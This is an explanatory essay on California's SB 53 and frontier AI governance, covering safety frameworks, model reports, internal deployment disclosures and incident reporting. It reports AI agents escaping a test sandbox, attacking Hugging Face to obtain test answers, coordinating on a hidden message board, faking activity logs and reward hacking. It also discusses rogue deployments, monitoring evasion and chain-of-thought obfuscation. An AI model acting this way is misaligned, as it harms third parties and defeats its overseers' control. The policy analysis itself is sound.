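The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The section doesn't define "material", and no official has to accept the justification. The developer also doesn't have to wait before acting on the new version. Anthropic goes further in its own policy and promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

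Suppose a company's framework says that outside experts will test whether each model can help people make biological weapons before it is released, but the company skips the test for one model to meet a launch date. Before SB 53, the company risked mainly its reputation. Now it has broken its duty to comply with the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If it also announces that it followed the framework, it has broken the rule against false statements as well. California has made the test compulsory for that company without having to judge whether the test is good, and the company can replace it with a better one without waiting for the Legislature.

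The rule against false statements applies to all frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, but only to large frontier developers' statements about following their frameworks.

The good-faith exception also requires a statement to be reasonable, so an executive who sincerely believes that all the promised tests took place, but never checked, might still break the rule by saying so. Because the exception covers only statements, under the law's wording a company that honestly misreads its own framework may be excused for saying that it complied, but not for failing to comply.

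### Why companies can promise very little

If the company in the example had written that it "may" consult outside experts, it could legally have skipped the test, because the duty to comply covers only what companies choose to promise.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much they do promise. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

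| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Their plans for models that escape human control mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for putting a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

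Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores partly reflect the AI industry's youth. But that can't explain why most AI companies fell so far short of what others had already promised, particularly on governance. A bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, not their conduct, so a careless company with an impressive framework would score higher than a careful one with a vague framework.

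Companies often use vague wording for the most important decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This describes an approach to outside assessors, as SB 53 requires, but doesn't commit OpenAI to using them.

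SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because a precise promise is easier to break. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its own policy, which included finishing a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that the safety risk was minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. If a company missed such a deadline today, it would be breaking the law if the deadline was in the framework it published under SB 53, but the same delay would not violate a promise only to test models "regularly".

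The EU's AI Act puts some pressure in the other direction. Developers can show that they comply with it by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. OpenAI also uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary of that document.

### Rewriting the promise

A company can also replace a strong promise with a weaker one. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that general commitment.

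The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay its own work only in narrower circumstances. In version 3.4, one such circumstance is that Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress in some other way. There must also be "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

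Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives several reasons. The tests were less conclusive than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Governments had also been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to build. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

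In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promised outside reviews of these reports in some circumstances.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments, and replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the pledge to pause was never as reliable as it seemed. Such a pledge matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it faced the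 situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals pressed on.

The remaining promise may rarely apply, because when two companies are nearly level, neither will think it has a clear lead. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the clause lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise.

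In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because it no longer fitted the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. He pointed out that the framework's first version had set a Critical threshold for models able to persuade almost anyone to act. OpenAI has since included a related risk, "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it calls its approach exploratory and sets no thresholds for that risk.

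Some revisions make a framework stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, even though this added about 20 percent to the computing required.

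Other changes are harder to judge. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its security standard for more dangerous models protect against sophisticated insiders, and it began applying the standard the same month. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, or the company may have dropped it because it could not meet it in time. SB 53 would now require the company to publish a justification for such a change if it was a material change to its legally required framework. Outsiders could then examine the company's reasoning, but the company could still make the change.

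### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the complaint concerned safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

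OpenAI replied that it meant to require them only for models that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

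The system card partly supports the critics. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also says that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement doesn't show that the model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than it had been about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, whereas for autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability.

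If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it had the safeguards anyway, because it says in the system card that it monitored internal use after the fact and that this would not have been adequate protection against these risks. In that case, OpenAI's belief that it had complied might excuse its public statements, but not its failure to have the safeguards. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

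A court would also have to decide which document the law covers. The Midas Project based its complaint on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The newer document sets out levels of cyber risk without listing the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so one could argue that the law still covers the older one. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

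Companies can therefore put their more ambitious promises in a document that SB 53 doesn't require them to follow. They still can't lie about those promises, because the false-statement rule covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that broke a voluntary promise would probably face no penalty under SB 53 if it admitted this, but it could be penalized if it claimed to have kept the promise.

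## Reports on models and on their use inside the company

A safety framework describes how a company will judge its models in general. To learn how it judged a particular model, outsiders read the model report, which the company publishes with the model and usually calls a system card.

These reports were voluntary until January 2026, when California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made them compulsory. By the time it releases a model, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can do this in a system card. The duty also covers a "substantially modified" version of an older model, but each company explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

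The law doesn't say how detailed a summary has to be. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A few vague sentences might satisfy the law, so a report's value depends mostly on what the company chooses to explain.

### How to test a claim in a model report

The Stanford HAI policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that readers ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. For claims about dangerous abilities, it also helps to ask under what conditions the company ran the test and what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

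Test conditions matter because a model's score depends on the help it gets. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance, for instance by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions or several attempts. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10 percent of its attempts, a company that allows one attempt will usually see it fail. But real hackers can often try again, and over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

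In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI concluded that the model could attack computer systems reliably enough to meet the consistency requirement of the company's "High" threshold, and that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, could not.

The evidence was the test on real web applications, where the new model succeeded 90 percent of the time and the old one 87 percent. That test only partly matches the claim, because it measures how reliably the attacks succeed but not whether a defender would have noticed them. If OpenAI relied on this test alone, its bar for passing must be between 87 and 90 percent.

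The conclusion doesn't follow from such a small gap. If each model's 102 attempts were independent, two equally consistent models would differ by at least that much roughly half the time by chance. This casts little doubt on OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, since the company applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It casts more doubt on the decision to keep GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level, which OpenAI based on that model's consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex did do better at carrying out whole attacks, but that was a different skill.

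### What reviewers found in the reports of 2025

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, asked similar questions about reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint in his AI Lab Watch review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, is that the companies didn't explain how they got from their results to their conclusions.

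OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with these scores was still below that threshold. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but it didn't give Opus 4's scores. The earlier model had already broken into two of the three networks.

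Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a score of 0.51 from an Anthropic model on part of a test of AI research skills. Anthropic later got 0.21 from the same model, and said the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers raised a Meta model's success rate on one set of hacking tests from 5 percent to 100 percent.

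He admits that he cherry-picked these examples because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore show how large the errors can be, but not how common they are. In every example, the error made the model look weaker than it was.

Two months later, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a real threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other comparison, and how the company interpreted the results. Companies can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and readers to see what a report is missing.

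*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then scored three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. The table gives the most criteria that each report met, at least partly, for any one test. Some criteria didn't apply to every test.

| Report | Criteria met for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
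| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

A report that combined the best practices of all three would have met 16 of 23, so the companies could have improved a lot just by copying one another. But none of the three gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions. Stein-Perlman had also criticised companies for this last omission.

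McCaslin helped write the standard and score the reports, so the scores are not independent evidence that the standard's criteria are the right ones. The cases that Reed and colleagues describe are more convincing. In one, OpenAI tested whether its models could find mistakes in virology procedures. It used a version of the test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version that required picking every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

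Reed and colleagues added the human scores that Google DeepMind had left out for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests than the model had, so that comparison favors the model.

Some things have improved since. California law now requires model reports, and companies have become more cautious about inconclusive results. In 2025, OpenAI classified o3 as below its biological threshold despite expert-level scores, but in 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

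Companies are also running more direct tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial described in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In the trial, people worked on a virology procedure with help from a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, with help from an older model, or with no AI help. Such a trial measures whether the model makes people more capable, which a multiple-choice test can't do.

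SB 53 still doesn't require most of the details in the STREAM checklist. It requires companies to summarise the extent of outside testers' involvement, but doesn't mention the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or access to the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit this information.

### Why release is too late for some risks

A model can do harm before its developer publishes a report on it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally.

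Delaney and colleagues argue that internal use of AI models can be riskier than public use. Internal models are usually more capable than any on sale, and some lack the safety filters that customers' versions have. They may also have access to the company's code, training systems, security controls and model weights. An employee could misuse such a model, or the model could take harmful action on its own.

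The risk grows as companies use models to automate AI research. A model that helps train its successor could corrupt the successor's training data or the tests meant to catch problems, and the damage could carry over into later models. Companies may also prefer to keep a model that greatly speeds up their research to themselves, so that competitors can't benefit from it. If they never released the model, SB 53 would not require a public report on it.

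METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Using the companies' most capable internal models, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected making one that hard to shut down to become substantially more feasible within months.

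Ordinary oversight works badly for models used inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders can observe the effects of a released model but not those of internal use. Internal models also change constantly through small updates and experimental versions, so a single assessment soon goes out of date.

### What companies could disclose about internal use

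Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can see how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Competitors learn about new models early and may speed up their own work |
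| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage a failure could do | The company may reveal proprietary methods or attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of tests for misbehavior | Experts can find weaknesses and help fix them | Attackers or misbehaving models may learn what to evade |
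| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company reviews its rules | Outsiders can judge whether the company controls its models responsibly | The company may examine itself less closely to avoid having to disclose problems |

The share of training changes that a human expert reviews is especially useful to report, because it can reveal a loss of oversight before anything goes wrong. If it fell from 90 percent to 20 percent in a year, readers would know the company had begun trusting its models with far more of their successors' development. Charnock and colleagues put it among their four priorities. The others are the differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the worrying behavior the company looks for and how it would respond.

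To reduce the risks, they suggest that companies publish broad summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could tell a regulator about a new family of models immediately but wait a little before telling the public. The delay would work well for facts that lose their commercial value quickly. These measures would do less to reduce racing between companies, since a competitor might learn even from a summary that it was falling behind.

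Disclosure of safeguards has already helped, though in these cases companies gave testers private access instead of publishing the details. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them access to non-public versions.

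Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check its report, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because the report leaves a written record that regulators could use if the truth later emerged. That is optimistic because the evidence about internal use stays on the company's own computers, so the truth may emerge only if an employee speaks up or something goes badly wrong.

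### Where reports on internal use go now

In California, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies can submit these summaries confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York will require similar summaries from 2027.

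SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and it requires summaries only of assessments the company has carried out. But a company can't avoid doing assessments, because it must describe in its safety framework how it assesses these risks, and it must comply with that framework.

Few people will read the summaries, because Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets the agency and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries. Cal OES's yearly report covers only incidents. The legislators who required the summaries may therefore never learn what is in them.

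The false-statement rule should still apply, since its wording isn't limited to public statements. But someone has to notice that a summary is false. The staff analysis of SB 53 estimates that Cal OES's duties under the law may cost the state in the low millions of dollars a year. If the agency spent $3 million a year entirely on specialists at $250,000 each, it could employ 12 people to handle every developer's summaries and incident reports.

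The EU asks for more specific information. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office a *Model Report*. Delaney and colleagues explain that in this report, the company must describe its security measures and how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The code binds only its signatories, and it is unclear whether the AI Act itself covers purely internal use.

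Companies also publish risk reports voluntarily, which can contain information outsiders would have been unlikely to discover. Developers often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning directly, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic accidentally trained models this way in at least two separate incidents, which affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, the company wrote that it wasn't sure how much the mistake had affected that model's reasoning.

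Delaney and colleagues want companies to build such reports around a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company would consider whether the model is able to cause harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether the company's controls would prevent it from doing so. An argument that a model is too weak to do harm will stop being valid as models improve, so they recommend presenting evidence on all three points. The company would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain anything it left out.

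They would require a new report within 14 days whenever something seriously undermines the previous safety case, such as a much more capable model or an unexpected security incident. Quarterly reports would catch gradual changes but are too infrequent on their own. Mythos Preview, for example, was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, and that whole period could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

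One part of the proposal may be too lenient. A company would only have to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. If one company released a dangerous model, others could more easily justify using equally dangerous models internally.

### Public or confidential

Business groups wanted more secrecy than SB 53 provides. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that even the confidential summaries could make people less safe if criminals or foreign governments stole them from Cal OES. They also thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary.

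Some information should stay confidential. A detailed account of how a company vets its staff and monitors access to its models would help a malicious employee. A description of its monitoring software could help a model evade the software, if the description ended up in the model's training data or the model found it online.

But confidentiality also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could work out why OpenAI's virology scores didn't show o3's progress because OpenAI had published the scores and said which version of the test it used. If the same scores had appeared only in a confidential summary, the few officials with access would have had to spot the problem themselves.

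SB 53 lets a company redact only what is necessary. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows. If a company cites cybersecurity to remove the number of times that testers got past its safeguards, readers will know that a number is missing, but not whether it was 2 or 200. No official has to approve the redaction beforehand. The business groups objected even to justifying redactions, and said it would be better not to require companies to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information at all.

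Splitting a report in two avoids some of these problems. Delaney and colleagues recommend a public summary of the risk that models misbehave and how the company controls them. Threats from employees, and the company's safeguards against them, would go in a confidential annex that only regulators would see.

Another option is to let an outside body see the confidential evidence and publish its conclusions. In METR's study, the four companies decided which of their non-public information could appear, but they couldn't veto the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers rely on the conclusions without seeing all the evidence, but they have to trust METR, because it alone judged which redactions mattered and any company could have left the study without the public knowing.

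SB 53 doesn't require a similar statement, so nobody outside the company has to confirm that the redacted text wouldn't change a reader's conclusions. Illinois will come closer to requiring this in 2028, when auditors will begin to see the unredacted versions.

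## Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports cover unplanned events, such as a model escaping its test environment or someone stealing a copy of its weights, while model reports cover the results of a company's planned tests.

Five things have to happen before anyone outside the company can learn from such an event. Someone at the company notices it, and someone there recognises that it is serious. The company tells an authority. Officials pick out the report and investigate it. Finally, they pass on what they have learned to people who can use it, such as lawmakers, other developers and possible victims. Any of these steps can fail, and they are most likely to fail for a *near miss*, where serious harm could have happened but didn't.

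### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the models as *agents*, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack.

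OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, and decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI later admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

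Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

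### Noticing an incident and recognising it

Monitoring may be weakest when companies test a model's full abilities, which is when they need it most. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. OpenAI had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. But a monitor can raise an alarm without blocking anything, so a company can measure a model's full abilities and still watch it.

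A law that requires companies to report an incident within days of discovering it doesn't help when they fail to discover it. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. It found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another.

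OpenAI's mistake on 27 June came at the next step, when the people who received the alert thought the problem was minor. Such mistakes are easier to see afterwards, since staff on call see only part of what is happening and many alerts turn out to be harmless. Still, a company that misjudges an event as minor won't report it, however strict the law is.

### California's definition, part by part

If the staff do think an event is serious, the company has to decide whether the law requires a report. SB 53 requires one for a *critical safety incident*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

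1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

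On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold".

The incident falls outside most of SB 53's definition because it didn't cause enough harm. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but no one died or was injured, so the incident doesn't count as a loss of control under the law. SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm came nowhere near the 50 casualties or billion dollars of damage that a catastrophic risk involves, so the incident doesn't fit that category either.

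California's legislators left this gap deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines its wording closely.

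They start with whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. When they wrote in July, the public knew that the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but not whether the agents had tried to hide it. An agent that simply uses every available means to finish a task isn't clearly deceiving anyone. The case for deception is now stronger, because outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Snow gave his view about two weeks before that report.

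Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception for evaluations. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exception to cover the test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better.

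The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. Almost any improvement in a model also increases the damage it could do. But hundreds of agents attacked a real company without instructions to do so, which arguably makes a similar attack on a hospital or a power network more likely than people had thought. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase or how large an increase is material. If the faked logs count as deception, Snow's conclusion probably depends on this requirement.

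A company has to answer these questions before it knows whether to file a report, and it can resolve any doubts in its own favor. Arnold and Llerena think this is backwards, because a report is supposed to supply the information needed to judge how serious an incident was.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, where criminals steal customer records from an AI company, but at Hugging Face the AI carried out the attack.

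### How quickly a company must report

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and a loss of control doesn't count until it has hurt someone. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to cause its first injury, the rule therefore applies only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

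SB 53 also doesn't define "discovering". A lawyers' checklist on Mondaq advises companies to define the term themselves. A company might then decide that it hasn't discovered an incident until its investigation is complete.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, but New York's reporting deadline is shorter and starts earlier. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

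The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a different trigger. Its section on incidents, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines by type of harm:

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident that a model caused, directly or indirectly, or probably caused |
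| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or could reasonably believe, that one has occurred | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
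| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Update at least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days after that |

The date from which a reporting deadline is counted can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose the New York, EU and California rules had all been in force and had covered the Hugging Face incident. If the deadlines had been counted from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. If OpenAI had already known enough on 27 June to start the count, California's deadline would have been 12 July, four days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

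The incident fits the EU's reporting trigger more easily than California's, because the code lists cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. It may still not qualify, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident overrides the code wherever the two conflict, and it is unclear whether the act covers purely internal use. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, but the other, an internal research model, was mainly responsible for the break-in. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident.

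### What a report contains and who reads it

California and New York ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

Such a report could easily leave out the most useful lesson of the Hugging Face incident, which is that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the agents' behavior, as its own investigation found. When the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, some agents learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment instead, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, Axios reports, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke in, copied the original and received a reward for completing the task. Any developer that trains agents in a similar way would want to know this.

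The EU's code would reveal more of this. Companies must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and their response in an initial report, and analyse the root causes by the final report. They must also keep relevant records for at least five years. The code says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

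Arnold and Llerena want American agencies to have the power to investigate incidents and to specify what reports must contain. Their questions about the Hugging Face incident include how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar events had happened before. They suggest that a company send a simple notice first and a full report once it has resolved the incident, so that reporting doesn't distract it during an emergency.

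Officials must then decide which reports deserve attention. Cal OES must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also file reports, and presumably so could a victim such as Hugging Face, but Cal OES doesn't have to review those. Ziosi and colleagues say that how reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, one of those colleagues, has since joined Cal OES.

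Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law defines reportable incidents so narrowly that an agency that received no reports couldn't easily tell whether companies were breaking the law or had nothing they had to report. Cal OES's first yearly summary, due in 2027, should offer some evidence.

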